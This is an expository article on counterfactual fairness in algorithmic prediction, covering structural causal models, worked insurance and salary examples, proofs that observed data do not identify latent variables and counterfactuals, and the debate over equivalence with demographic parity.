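# Counterfactual fairness and the identifiability of its latent variables

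## What counterfactual fairness is and why it needs latent variables

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for predictions about people, such as an estimate of how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. A prediction meets the criterion if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. The characteristic that must not influence the prediction is called the protected attribute, written A. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the criterion as an alternative to fairness measures that compare group statistics. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it from single predictions to sets of predictions.

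Nobody can observe the same person with two different values of the protected attribute A. To work out what would have happened under the other value, an analyst has to decide what about the person would have stayed the same. Much of that, such as how aggressively someone drives or how much a student knows, is not in the data. These unobserved causes are latent variables, written U, and the analyst has to infer them from the data. Identifiability is the question of whether that inference has a single right answer.

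### Structural causal models

Kusner and colleagues use structural causal models, which they took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model consists of observed variables, latent variables U that no observed variable causes, a probability distribution over U, and an equation for each observed variable that computes it from its causes. In the causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. The graph must not contain loops, so that the values of U determine the values of all the observed variables. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats one setting of U as one person at one moment.

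The standard example is an insurer who wants to predict a driver's accident rate Y. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. Let X be the redness of the car on some numerical scale, U the driver's aggressiveness, and A = 1 for members of the group. Kusner and colleagues use a linear model, which with convenient numbers becomes

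$$X = 2A + U, \qquad Y = 3U.$$

Suppose that U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of A, and that half of all drivers belong to the group, so A has variance 0.25. Y is then a score relative to the average driver and can be negative. X, unlike Y, is a descendant of A, meaning a variable that A affects directly or through other variables.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others unchanged, much as an experimenter assigns a treatment regardless of what the patient would have chosen. Setting A to 0 for everyone gives X = U and leaves Y = 3U. A counterfactual also involves an intervention, but it applies to a specific person we already know something about, and calculating it takes three steps.

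Computing a counterfactual for a driver with A = 1 and a car of redness 2.5 takes three steps. The first, abduction, infers the latent variables from the evidence, which here gives U = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The second, action, intervenes to set A to 0. The third, prediction, runs the altered equations with the inferred U. The driver's car would have had redness 0.5, and the accident rate would still have been 1.5. Abduction yields a single number in this model, but more often it yields a posterior distribution, which is a range of values of U with probabilities updated given the evidence.

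### The definition

Kusner and colleagues call a predictor Ŷ counterfactually fair if, for every combination of x and a, every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′,

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \,\big|\, x, a\big) \;=\; P\big(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \,\big|\, x, a\big).$$

The subscript of Ŷ gives the value A is set to. The left side is the distribution of the prediction for this person as things are. The right side is its distribution after an intervention that switches A to a′. Both sides condition on the same evidence, X = x and A = a, because abduction uses it to update the distribution of U. Once A switches, X takes whatever value the equations give, so the car's colour can differ between the two worlds even though both sides condition on X = x.

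Plecko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, object that the notation is ambiguous between a claim about each individual and a claim about the average over everyone who shares x and a. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that the capital U marks a random variable, so the equation means equality in distribution given x and a. A stricter version would require the two predictions to be equal with probability one. Both versions hold for a predictor that is a fixed function of variables A does not affect, which is the kind Kusner and colleagues set out to build, so the dispute makes no difference there.

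"Counterfactual Fairness" proves in its first lemma that any function of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. Intervening on A does not change its non-descendants, so it does not change any function of them. The latent variables U are useful because they are non-descendants of A by construction. When the protected attribute is race or sex, it may well affect nearly everything in a person's file, which leaves U as almost the only fair input to a predictor.

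The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, prove that a predictor may also use descendants of A if it combines a person's actual and counterfactual features symmetrically, for example by averaging them. The driver's two values of X are 2.5 and 0.5, and their average is 1.5 whichever world is the real one. This approach still needs the latent variable, because computing the counterfactual value, 0.5, required abduction.

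### What the insurer should do about race

The insurer has records of X, A and Y for past customers but cannot see U. As a precaution, it might leave race out and regress Y on X alone. The least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is 3 and the variance is 4 × 0.25 + 1 = 2, so the slope is 1.5. The driver's prediction is 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. Had the driver belonged to the other group, it would have been 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An intercept would shift both predictions equally. The driver's actual accident rate is 1.5 in both worlds, so ignoring race has introduced a penalty of 3 for belonging to the group.

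Regressing Y on both X and A gives 3X − 6A. This prediction is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 for the actual driver and 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 for the same driver in the other world. The two are equal because X = 2A + U, so 3X − 6A = 3(2A + U) − 6A = 3U. The regression carries out the abduction implicitly, and it needs the protected attribute to do so.

Ordinary regression succeeds here because race has no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues contrast this with a university that predicts graduates' success in a world that discriminates against some of them, so that A affects Y itself. If Y were 3U + A, regression on X and A would return 3U + A, and changing our driver's group would lower the prediction from 2.5 to 1.5. The analyst then has to isolate U and predict from it alone.

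A fair predictor can look unfair if we compare different people who have the same X. Suppose a second driver has A = 0 and the same car, X = 2.5. This driver's U is 2.5, and 3X − 6A is 7.5, compared with 1.5 for the first driver. The two drivers have equally red cars and different races, and they get very different prices, but they also differ in aggressiveness. In the supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing two people who share X differs from comparing one person with the same person in another world, and that a counterfactually fair predictor will in general fail the first test.

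### Three levels of assumption and the FairLearning algorithm

How much an analyst must assume depends on what goes into the predictor. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- **Level 1** uses only observed non-descendants of A. The analyst needs to know roughly which variables come causally before which, and nothing about U. The drawback is that few observed variables may qualify, or none.
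- **Level 2** postulates latent variables, on the basis of knowledge of the subject, that influence the observed variables without fully determining them. What the data reveal about a person reaches the predictor through the posterior distribution P(U | x, a).
- **Level 3** postulates fully deterministic equations. A common choice is an additive model, in which each observed variable equals some function of its causes plus a noise term, a latent variable that stands for everything else. Subtraction then gives the noise term exactly, as it did for the driver, and the noise term becomes an input to the predictor.

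Higher levels extract more information from the data but require stronger assumptions. Kusner and colleagues tried Levels 2 and 3 on law school records, with a student's knowledge as the latent variable at Level 2.

Their algorithm, FairLearning, starts from a finished causal model. For each person in the training data, it draws several samples of U from the posterior P(U | x, a). If the posterior has no formula, it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique for sampling from distributions that are hard to compute. It then pairs each sample with the person's recorded outcome and any observed non-descendants of A, and fits a predictor g to this enlarged dataset by minimising the prediction error. For a new applicant, it averages g over the applicant's posterior. The outcome Y is the training target, but the algorithm does not use it to infer anyone's U, because a new applicant has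 no outcome yet.

A small change to the red car model shows how sampling affects predictions. Let X = 2A + U + E, where E is a taste for red that is unrelated to aggression and, like U, follows a standard normal distribution. The first driver's record now determines only the sum, U + E = 0.5. The posterior for U is normal with mean 0.25 and variance 0.5. With squared error and plenty of data, FairLearning fits g(U) = 1.5U rather than 3U, because a sampled U only partly tracks the U that produced the accidents. The driver's prediction is 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, whereas the posterior mean of 3U is 0.75. So uncertainty about U reduces accuracy, and this way of training on samples reduces it further.

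The lemma covers g(U), but the insurer uses an average of g computed from x and a. In this example the average is the same in both worlds, because E is equally spread in both groups and U + E is 0.5 either way. If colour were a noisier sign of aggression in one group than in the other, the two averages would generally differ.

All of this takes the causal model as given, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a lot. They write that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is ...", because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and experiments. They recommend treating whatever remains of the model after testing as conjecture, open to revision if someone later measures a previously hidden variable.

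### Demographic parity and Pearl's three rungs

Demographic parity is the usual candidate for a simpler criterion that avoids the difficulties of latent variables. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group: P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). Anyone with the predictions and the group labels can check it. The insurer's fair formula satisfies it, because 3X − 6A equals 3U and U is independent of A. The formula that ignores race violates it by 3 points on average.

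Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that the two criteria are practically equivalent. Silva replied in a note that neither implies the other. Loftus and colleagues had already given an example in which group rates are equal but individuals are not treated equally. Let A and U each be 0 or 1, with U set by a fair coin flip, and let the prediction equal A when U is 1 and 1 − A when U is 0. Half of each group receives a 1, but every person would have received the opposite prediction in the other group, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair if the observed data reveal U.

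Counterfactual fairness does not generally imply parity. Suppose the region where people's grandparents lived is correlated with race for historical reasons, but race did not cause it. A predictor based on region alone is counterfactually fair by the lemma, yet its predictions will be distributed differently across races. Counterfactual fairness does imply parity in the special case when the data determine U exactly, U is independent of A, and the predictor uses nothing apart from U that varies with A. The red car example is such a case, so it is a somewhat misleading guide to how the two criteria relate in general.

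The two criteria address different kinds of question. Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, match to seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung, association, covers what we can learn about one variable from another, such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. The second, intervention, covers what would happen if someone acted, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. Demographic parity is on the first rung and counterfactual fairness is on the third.

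Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a question on one rung can be answered only with information from that rung or a higher one. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that data from one rung almost always leave questions on higher rungs open. So even if we could imagine a perfect experiment that assigned race at random, it would not by itself show how any one person would have fared had their race been different.

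### Three meanings of "identifiable"

Something is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Researchers in this field may ask whether the model's equations, one person's U, or the counterfactual prediction is identifiable, and an argument about one of these often does not apply to the others.

The equations are the hardest to pin down because, as Loftus and colleagues point out, one can always rescale a latent variable and adjust the equations to match. For example, if we replace U with W = 2U, the equations become X = 2A + W/2 and Y = 1.5W. The driver who had U = 0.5 now has W = 1, but the new model generates exactly the same data as the old one, so no dataset could favour either version.

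The equations must be specified before we can ask whether an individual's U can be computed. If X = 2A + U, then U = X − 2A. But if the equation has a second latent variable, as in X = 2A + U + E, we can't compute U even if we know the equations exactly, because a single measurement of X can't separate U from E.

Neither of these failures necessarily changes the counterfactual prediction. Our driver's car would have had redness 0.5 whether the model uses U or W. The same is true in the model with E, because the sum U + E stays the same in the counterfactual world. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, develop this observation into a general theory. They define exogenous isomorphism, a relation under which two models may have different latent variables and still agree on every counterfactual. It is therefore unnecessary to recover U in full. Silva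 similarly remarks that it does not matter in principle whether a fair predictor takes as input U or the list of values that the person's X would take in each group.

A verdict of fair or unfair therefore requires the counterfactual prediction to be identifiable, and it usually isn't. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that observed data and a complete causal graph do not in general determine it, because they leave open the cross-world dependence, which is how a person's X in one group relates to the same person's X in the other. The equation X = 2A + U fixes this dependence by assumption. It uses the same U in both worlds, so a change of group shifts everyone's X by exactly 2 and keeps people in the same order. The red car calculation rests on that assumption, and accident records could not confirm it.

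A person's own U still matters when someone gives it a meaning. An analyst who says that a predictor rewards knowledge and not background is making a claim about U itself, and agreement on the counterfactuals does not establish that claim. Loftus and colleagues nevertheless favour latent variables with a clear meaning in their domain, because other people can then dispute them and perhaps one day measure them.

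### Building a predictor and auditing one

The demands also depend on whether the task is to build a predictor or to audit one. Someone who builds a predictor chooses its inputs and can fall back to Level 1 if the latent variables look too doubtful. Silva notes that even a coin flip is counterfactually fair, though useless. An auditor has to take the predictor as it is. If an insurer charges 1.5X, the auditor must work out what each customer's X would have been in the other group, which the data tend not to determine.

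Kusner and colleagues designed their definition for people building predictors. For an existing decision, they consider a different quantity useful, the probability of sufficiency. This is the probability that the decision would have been different under another value of A, given x, a and the decision itself. An auditor can sensibly treat the decision as evidence about the person's U, but a builder cannot, because the predictor that would make the decision does not exist yet.

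Plecko and Bareinboim find counterfactual fairness inadequate for detecting bias, even when the causal model is fully known. In their example, a company pays its staff partly by performance. Women perform one unit better than men on average, and a biased executive adds one unit to men's pay. With A = 1 for men, performance is X = −A + U₁ and salary is Y = A + X + U₂. Changing a person's sex leaves their salary unchanged, so the salaries satisfy the criterion, although men earn more than women for the same performance. Silva objects that the example contains only an existing outcome and no predictor, and that the criterion was never meant for diagnosing existing outcomes. Silva adds that path-specific versions of the criterion, which treat each causal path from A separately, can handle such cases. This is a fair defence of the definition as a recipe for building predictors, but Silva thereby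 concedes that it can miss bias in an audit, where a total effect of zero can conceal two effects that cancel.

Auditors who want to measure counterfactual fairness may have to accept a range instead of a single number. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) starts from the premise that counterfactual probabilities usually remain undetermined even when the true causal diagram is known, so it puts bounds on the measure of unfairness.

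## Proofs that observed data do not determine the latent variables

Suppose an insurer has unlimited records of drivers' race and car colour, and no hidden factor influences both. The insurer can then work out the exact distribution of car colour within each racial group, but not what colour of car a particular driver would have had in the other group. Each proof of this constructs two causal models that generate identical data but imply different counterfactuals for the same person.

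### Relabelling the latent variable

Loftus and colleagues start from a general fact about probability, which is that one can write any conditional distribution as a structural equation. Let F_a be the distribution function of X in group a, so that F_a(x) is the share of the group whose X is at most x. Its inverse turns a share back into a value of X. If U is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of A, then the equation

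$$X = F_A^{-1}(U)$$

reproduces the distribution of X in every group exactly. U is a person's rank within their own group, written as a fraction. The equation looks like a causal mechanism, but all we have done is rewrite the data, without learning anything about how people choose cars.

In the red car example, redness is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both groups, with mean 0 when A = 0 and mean 2 when A = 1. The driver with A = 1 and redness 2.5 is half a standard deviation above the group mean, so U, the driver's rank within the group, is about 0.69. If we set A to 0 and keep U, the driver's redness becomes 0.5, which has the same rank in the other group. The equation X = 2A + U gave the same answer. The two versions of U differ only in their units, since U is a rank here and a number of standard deviations in the equation.

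Loftus and colleagues then relabel U with an arbitrary invertible function g. Doubling U is a simple case. The new latent variable is U′ = g(U), and the new equation applies the inverse of g to U′, then uses the result as U in the original equation. As long as g is the same for everyone, no counterfactual changes.

A relabelling that differs between the groups is another matter. Suppose we keep U as it is in group 0 and replace it with 1 − U in group 1:

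$$X = \begin{cases} F_0^{-1}(U) & \text{if } A = 0,\\ F_1^{-1}(1-U) & \text{if } A = 1. \end{cases}$$

If U is uniform, so is 1 − U, so replacing U with 1 − U in one group does not change the distribution of X in either group. The driver's record now implies that 1 − U = 0.69, so U = 0.31, and the counterfactual redness is −0.5. Under this model, whoever has the reddest car in one group would have had the least red car in the other. If U is instead normally distributed, the model is X = 2A + (−1)^A U.

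The insurer's formula 3X − 6A was counterfactually fair under the original model. Under the reversed model, the driver's actual prediction is still 1.5, but it would have been 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 in the other group. The same formula is therefore not counterfactually fair under the reversed model, even though the data are the same.

The accident records also carry information about U, so they would rule out the reversed model if the insurer could assume that race has no effect on anyone's accidents. Without that assumption, we can reverse the accident equation as well, to Y = 3(−1)^A U, and the model again fits every record. Race then raises some people's accident rates and lowers others', and the effects cancel out within each group. The insurer therefore cannot rule out the reversal from the records alone, without an assumption about whom race affects.

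Hardly anyone believes that changing a person's race would reverse the ranking, but many less extreme models also fit the data. For example, a model could move everyone in group 1 half-way round the ranking, or let each person's rank in the other group depend partly on chance. The assumption that people keep exactly the same rank is also rather strong, because it implies that race never affects two people with the same rank differently.

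Loftus and colleagues connect this to an old division in statistics. Statisticians have traditionally stuck to quantities they can calculate from each counterfactual distribution separately, such as the average effect of a treatment. Single-world models specify only those distributions. Counterfactual fairness needs a cross-world model, which also specifies how the distributions are linked for the same person.

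### A correlation that no data can reveal

Silva assumes that X₀ and X₁, the values of X that a person would have in group 0 and in group 1, are jointly normal, with means μ₀ and μ₁, standard deviations σ₀ and σ₁, and correlation r. Silva also assumes ignorability, meaning that the pair (X₀, X₁) is statistically independent of the person's actual group. Under these assumptions, the data determine both means and both standard deviations, leaving r as the only undetermined parameter.

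Silva's predictor is the person's standardised score within their own group:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}.$$

It satisfies demographic parity, since the scores have mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. To see whether it is counterfactually fair, take a person in group 0 with a score of 1. By the usual formula for two correlated normal variables, this person's score in group 1 would have been distributed as N(r, 1 − r²), where the second number is the variance. The table shows the results for several values of r. Its last column gives the average squared gap between a person's two scores over the whole population, which is 2 − 2r.

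| Correlation r | Counterfactual score of a person who scores 1 | Probability that it is below 1 | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | N(0.9, 0.19) | 59% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | N(0.5, 0.75) | 72% | 1 |
| 0 | N(0, 1) | 84% | 2 |
| −1 | exactly −1 | 100% | 4 |

Only the first row satisfies the definition. The actual score is a fixed number, so its distribution can match the counterfactual one only if r = 1. The row for r = 0.9 seems to me the most informative, because most social scientists would be pleased with a correlation that high, but the counterfactual score still has a standard deviation of 0.44.

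More data do not help determine r, because each person's record contains X₀ or X₁ but never both, so the probability of the records does not depend on r. Assigning race at random would not help either, since it would still give X₀ for some people and X₁ for others.

The same problem arises with other distributions and other predictors. Silva observes that for a predictor that merely respects demographic parity, an adversary can choose a world that explains the data but makes the predictor unfair. Suppose that X₀ and X₁ are independent, as in the case r = 0. A person's actual X then carries no information about what their X would have been in the other group, so the counterfactual prediction has the same distribution for everyone in the group. The actual prediction can match that distribution for every x only if the predictor ignores X. So if A may affect X, any predictor whose output depends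 on X is unfair in at least one model that fits the data.

An analyst could drop the requirement for individuals and ask only that intervening on A leave the average prediction unchanged, which an experiment could in principle test. Kusner and colleagues rejected this criterion because it allows strong discrimination against half the population if the other half is favoured equally. The last row of the table is an example. They call the reply that no such balancing happens in practice "just a counterfactual claim in disguise".

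#### What a noise term assumes

Silva warns that even experts can misread an equation as short as X = A + e. Here A is a protected attribute on a continuous scale, such as age, and e is a single noise term shared by every counterfactual version of a person. An analyst who knows only the joint distribution of A and X, and who wants a linear predictor that satisfies demographic parity, will choose X − A or a multiple of it, because that is the combination uncorrelated with A. Under X = A + e, X − A equals e, so the predictor is counterfactually fair and demographic parity appears to have been enough to make it so.

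In a second equation, X = A + e_A, the noise has a separate value for each age A. Silva draws these values from a Gaussian process, which here means a set of normal variables, one for each age, with whatever correlations the modeller chooses. If the noise has the same mean and variance at every age, no experiment can distinguish this equation from the original. But X − A now equals e_A, which changes when the person's age changes, so the predictor is no longer fair. X − A was fair under the original equation because the same noise term applied at every age, not because of parity.

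#### Three models of one trial

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, treats the same gap more generally. The running example is a fictitious randomised trial in which each patient receives a dose t between 0 and 10, and the health outcome is normally distributed with mean 10 sin(πt/14) and variance 1. One patient, Alice, received dose 4 and had an outcome of 5. The question is what her outcome would have been at dose 6.

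In the trial, the average outcome is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, so Alice did badly for someone on that dose. De Lara fits three models to the trial data, and each gives a different counterfactual outcome for Alice.

- In the rank-preserving model, Alice's noise term is the same at both doses. Alice would have done equally badly relative to other patients, with an outcome of about 6.9.
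- In the rank-reversing model, the noise term changes sign above dose 5, and Alice's outcome would have been about 12.6.
- In the Gaussian process model, the noise terms at nearby doses are similar but not identical. Alice's outcome would have been normally distributed around 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

All three agree on every result the trial could produce, including the full distribution of outcomes at each dose. De Lara concludes that the choice between them is arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

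De Lara also points out that in a model with additive noise, changing a coefficient alters the predictions that an experiment could test, but people still keep their ranks. This matters for checking the robustness of a fairness analysis, because an analyst could fit a dozen additive models that all give the same verdict without ever varying the assumption it depends on, that people keep their ranks.

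De Lara wants to keep counterfactuals because definitions of fairness for individuals rely on them, and proposes specifying a model in two separate parts. The analyst first estimates the distribution under each intervention from evidence, then chooses the link between the distributions and states that it is an assumption. This makes the assumption easier to see and vary, but gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

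### When the full causal diagram is known

The examples so far involve a single variable X. Plecko and Bareinboim prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the counterfactuals cannot, in general, be calculated even with more measured variables and a complete diagram of which affects which.

Their proposition assumes that the latent variables behind different observed variables are independent, which rules out unmeasured confounding, and that the analyst knows the whole diagram. It also assumes at least one mediator, a variable that A affects and that affects the outcome. Even under these generous assumptions, the data do not identify the effect of changing A for an individual, or the average effect among people who share the same A and the same mediators. Each reading of counterfactual fairness requires one of these effects to be zero.

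The mediators cause the difficulty because the definition conditions on them. Without mediators or confounding, the outcomes of one group show what the other group's outcomes would have been. Once we single out people with a particular exam result, and their group affected that result, we need to know what results those same people would have had in the other group. Plecko and Bareinboim show that, under their standard assumptions, the data and diagram identify the total effect of A and its direct and indirect parts. This also holds within one protected group and among people who share characteristics that A did not cause, such as age. But they show that identification fails when the analyst conditions on something that A affected.

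To illustrate the proposition they return to the company with the biased executive, where A = 1 for men, X = −A + U₁ is performance and Y = A + X + U₂ is salary. They compare it with an alternative model that has the same salary equation but a different one for performance:

$$X = -A + (-1)^{A}\,U_1.$$

U₁ is normal with mean 0, so reversing its sign for men changes neither the data nor the diagram. Suppose a man's performance is −0.5, which is above the male average of −1. In the original model, his performance as a woman would have been 0.5, and the gain would have exactly offset the loss of the executive's bonus for men. In the alternative model, his performance as a woman would still have been −0.5, and he would have lost the bonus, so being a man raises his salary by one unit. In the same model, being a man lowers the salary of a man with a performance of −1.5 by one unit. The company's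 records are therefore consistent both with counterfactually fair salaries and with salaries that are unfair to almost everybody.

The proposition does not affect Level 1 predictors, since the diagram alone shows that A has no effect on them. Plecko and Bareinboim mention that stronger assumptions, such as monotonicity, can restore identification. Monotonicity roughly means that a change of group can move people's outcomes in only one direction. They object, however, to demanding that analysts provide a complete structural model. In their view, this requires assumptions "orders of magnitude stronger" than a diagram does, and might require reading decision-makers' minds or seeing a company's internal systems.

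Silva answers other parts of their critique but does not contest this proposition. Contesting it would be odd, since the Gaussian example in the same note depends on the same gap. For the harder path-specific versions of the criterion, Silva suggests that partial identification, which yields a range instead of a single value, is probably the right approach.

Silva replies that the criterion is meant for building predictors, but a builder who uses X relies on an untestable model just as much as an auditor does. Someone who had to predict these salaries fairly would predict U₁, which equals A + X in the original model. In the alternative model, A + X equals (−1)^A U₁, which changes sign when the person's sex changes, so the same predictor is not counterfactually fair. The man with a performance of −0.5 gets a prediction of 0.5 and would have got −0.5 as a woman.

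### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

These proofs wouldn't matter much if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, which is easy to check. Rosenblatt and Witter claim to prove this equivalence with two theorems, one for each direction, and support it with experiments on law school records and other data. One theorem is correct under a condition they state, but the other is disputed.

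#### From counterfactual fairness to parity

Their Theorem 5 says that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The condition is that the latent variables are independent of the protected attribute. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that the original definition does not state this, but they know of no causal model in the fairness literature that has arrows pointing into A. They also argue for it on moral grounds, since a person's worthiness should not depend on their race. In condensed form, the proof is a chain of three equalities:

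$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}=y \mid A=a') = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid A=a').$$

The first equality averages the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a. The second uses the independence of U and A, which makes the two groups interchangeable once we set A to the same value for both. The third holds because setting A to a′ changes nothing for people who already have that value.

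Silva accepts this direction for the basic version of the criterion, with predictors built only from such latent variables. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for university admissions without confounding, and Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, relate it to ignorability within the sample. Kusner and colleagues proved a version in 2017 for the case where a person's record determines the latent variables exactly. A predictor that averages over an uncertain U does not meet this condition.

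Auditors can use this implication as a test without knowing U. The insurer's race-blind formula 1.5X violates parity, so if there is no confounding, an auditor can conclude that it is not counterfactually fair, whichever structural equations are correct. But passing the test does not prove that a formula is fair. The formula 3X − 6A passes and, as we have seen, is fair under one model of the data and unfair under another.

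A failed test also does not show where the problem lies. In autumn 1973, Berkeley's graduate programmes admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Loftus and colleagues recount that each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. Women had applied more often to the most selective departments. On these figures, admissions failed both parity and the basic version of counterfactual fairness. Whether they were unfair depends on what one thinks of the influences on women's choice of department.

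#### From parity to counterfactual fairness

Rosenblatt and Witter state in Theorem 4 that any predictor that satisfies demographic parity "can be modified into" a way of estimating latent variables together with a counterfactually fair predictor. To prove this, they take a predictor Ŷ′ that satisfies parity, define the latent variable as its output, u = Ŷ′(x, a), and define a new predictor that returns u. By parity, u is independent of A, as a latent variable should be. The new predictor does not take A as an input, so it returns u in both the actual and counterfactual worlds, and they conclude that it is counterfactually fair.

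The problem is that the proof calculates u from x and a, which can both be different in the counterfactual world. It keeps u fixed anyway because u is now called a latent variable. That name does not show that u would have stayed the same if the person had belonged to another group, which is the question in counterfactual fairness. In Silva's example, the proof takes one person's score of 1 as their latent variable and therefore treats 1 as their counterfactual score too. If r = 0.5, the counterfactual score would actually have been a draw from N(0.5, 0.75).

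Silva identifies the error as reification, treating a mathematical construct as if it were a real thing. The uniform U in X = F_A^{-1}(U) is such a construct. One can always define it, but defining it does not make it a cause of X. Silva adds that the proof does not address the dependence between a person's counterfactuals, or even include an equation that generates X from A and the supposed latent variable. Silva considers the mistake common and admits to having made it too.

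Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this. They note that *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) had shown that a predictor can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair when the causal model is given in advance. They say that in their own setting they are given only the predictor and can "build a causal model of our choice". They describe the model in their proof as trivial. Silva finds it hard to tell what the claim then means. The modified predictor produces the same outputs as the original, so if the theorem were true, every predictor that satisfies parity would have to be counterfactually fair, whether or not its designer had imagined any latent variables.

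I think a statement close to Theorem 4 is true, although it does not support their argument. If a predictor satisfies parity and ignorability holds, then the predictor is counterfactually fair under some causal model that fits the data. We can build such a model by matching each person with a counterfactual version in the other group who gets the same prediction, which is possible because the predictions have the same distribution in both groups. But Silva's argument shows that if the predictor uses X, it is unfair under another model that fits the same data. Together, the two results are another proof that the data do not determine whether the predictor is counterfactually fair.

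The same gap affects one of the benchmark methods Rosenblatt and Witter recommend. The method standardises each person's unfair score within their group, then converts it to the scale of the whole population. Apart from the final rescaling, this is Silva's Gaussian predictor. Rosenblatt and Witter regard the method as counterfactually fair after the trivial modification, but this is true only if people would have kept the same rank in the other group.

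Loftus and colleagues used a coin-flip predictor as an example of unfairness. In another example, Rosenblatt and Witter count essentially the same predictor as counterfactually fair, because each person has an even chance of a 1 in either group. The definition can support both verdicts, because the two distributions are equal if nothing in the record bears on the latent variable but differ once the record reveals it.

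Silva rebutted the claim of equivalence in February 2024, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still presents it as an established result. On that basis, the paper criticizes counterfactual fairness for failing to detect discrimination by proxy, meaning discrimination through variables that stand in for the protected attribute.

### When the two criteria do coincide

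Parity implies counterfactual fairness if we assume enough about the world. For example, suppose we know that X = 2A + U, where U is independent of A and has the same value in the actual and counterfactual worlds, and we consider only linear formulas in X and A. Parity then requires the coefficient of A to be −2 times the coefficient of X. The formula reduces to a multiple of U plus a constant, so it is counterfactually fair.

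Both assumptions are necessary. If each group has its own noise, the argument fails as it did for X = A + e_A. It also fails if the predictor can be nonlinear. Suppose the equation is right, U is symmetric around 0, and a predictor returns X for people in group 0 and −(X − 2) for people in group 1. The prediction is then U in group 0 and −U in group 1, so it satisfies parity, but changing a person's group would reverse the sign of their prediction. A flexible machine learning model trained to satisfy parity is therefore not guaranteed to be counterfactually fair, even if the analyst has the causal equations right.

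Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, look for a different kind of equivalence that depends on how the data came about. In their main example, a system predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In this example, race affects the predictors, such as past convictions, and which crimes the police report and prosecute, but not whether the person commits a crime. The recorded outcome is therefore a biased measurement of the true one. Anthis and Veitch prove that in this setting a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity. When the bias comes from how people entered the dataset, they find that counterfactual fairness corresponds to other group measures.

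These results rest on three assumptions. The first is that the protected attribute has no common cause with the other variables. The second is that its association with the outcome is purely spurious, so once we know a person's group, only the part of their record unaffected by the group carries information about the outcome. The third is faithfulness, which means that no causal effects cancel each other out exactly.

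The faithfulness assumption rules out Silva's counterexamples. The standardised score satisfies parity because A affects it in two ways, through X and through the subtraction of the group mean, and the two effects cancel in the aggregate. Faithfulness excludes all such cancellations, so a predictor can satisfy parity only by avoiding the descendants of A, and it is then counterfactually fair by the lemma of Kusner and colleagues. The equivalence is correct under this assumption, but Anthis and Veitch suggest using it to enforce counterfactual fairness with existing tools for group fairness. A tool that adjusts a predictor until the group distributions match may well do so by cancellation, which would violate the assumption.

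## Theorems that recover latent variables under added assumptions

An analyst who wants a single counterfactual has to rule out the rival models by assumption. Several theorems establish which assumptions are enough. The theorems differ in how much of what they assume could be refuted by data, but data usually cannot refute the part that determines the counterfactual.

Suppose test scores follow a normal distribution in two groups, with mean 150 and standard deviation 10 in group 0, and mean 156 and standard deviation 12 in group 1. No hidden factor influences both group and score. A person in group 0 scored 160. What this person would have scored in group 1 depends on the assumption:

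- If belonging to group 1 adds the same number of points to everyone's score, the answer is 160 + 6 = 166.
- If people keep their rank, the person stays one standard deviation above the group mean, and the answer is 156 + 12 = 168.
- If the ranking reverses, the person ends up one standard deviation below the mean, and the answer is 156 − 12 = 144.

The first answer is inconsistent with the scores, since adding 6 points to every score would leave both groups with the same spread. The other two answers fit the scores equally well.

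### Additive noise

The answer of 166 comes from an additive noise model, X = g(A) + U, where g can be any function and U is independent of A. This model identifies U up to a constant, because subtracting the group mean from a score leaves U minus its mean. Any other additive model that fits the data only shifts a constant between g and U, so it gives the same counterfactuals.

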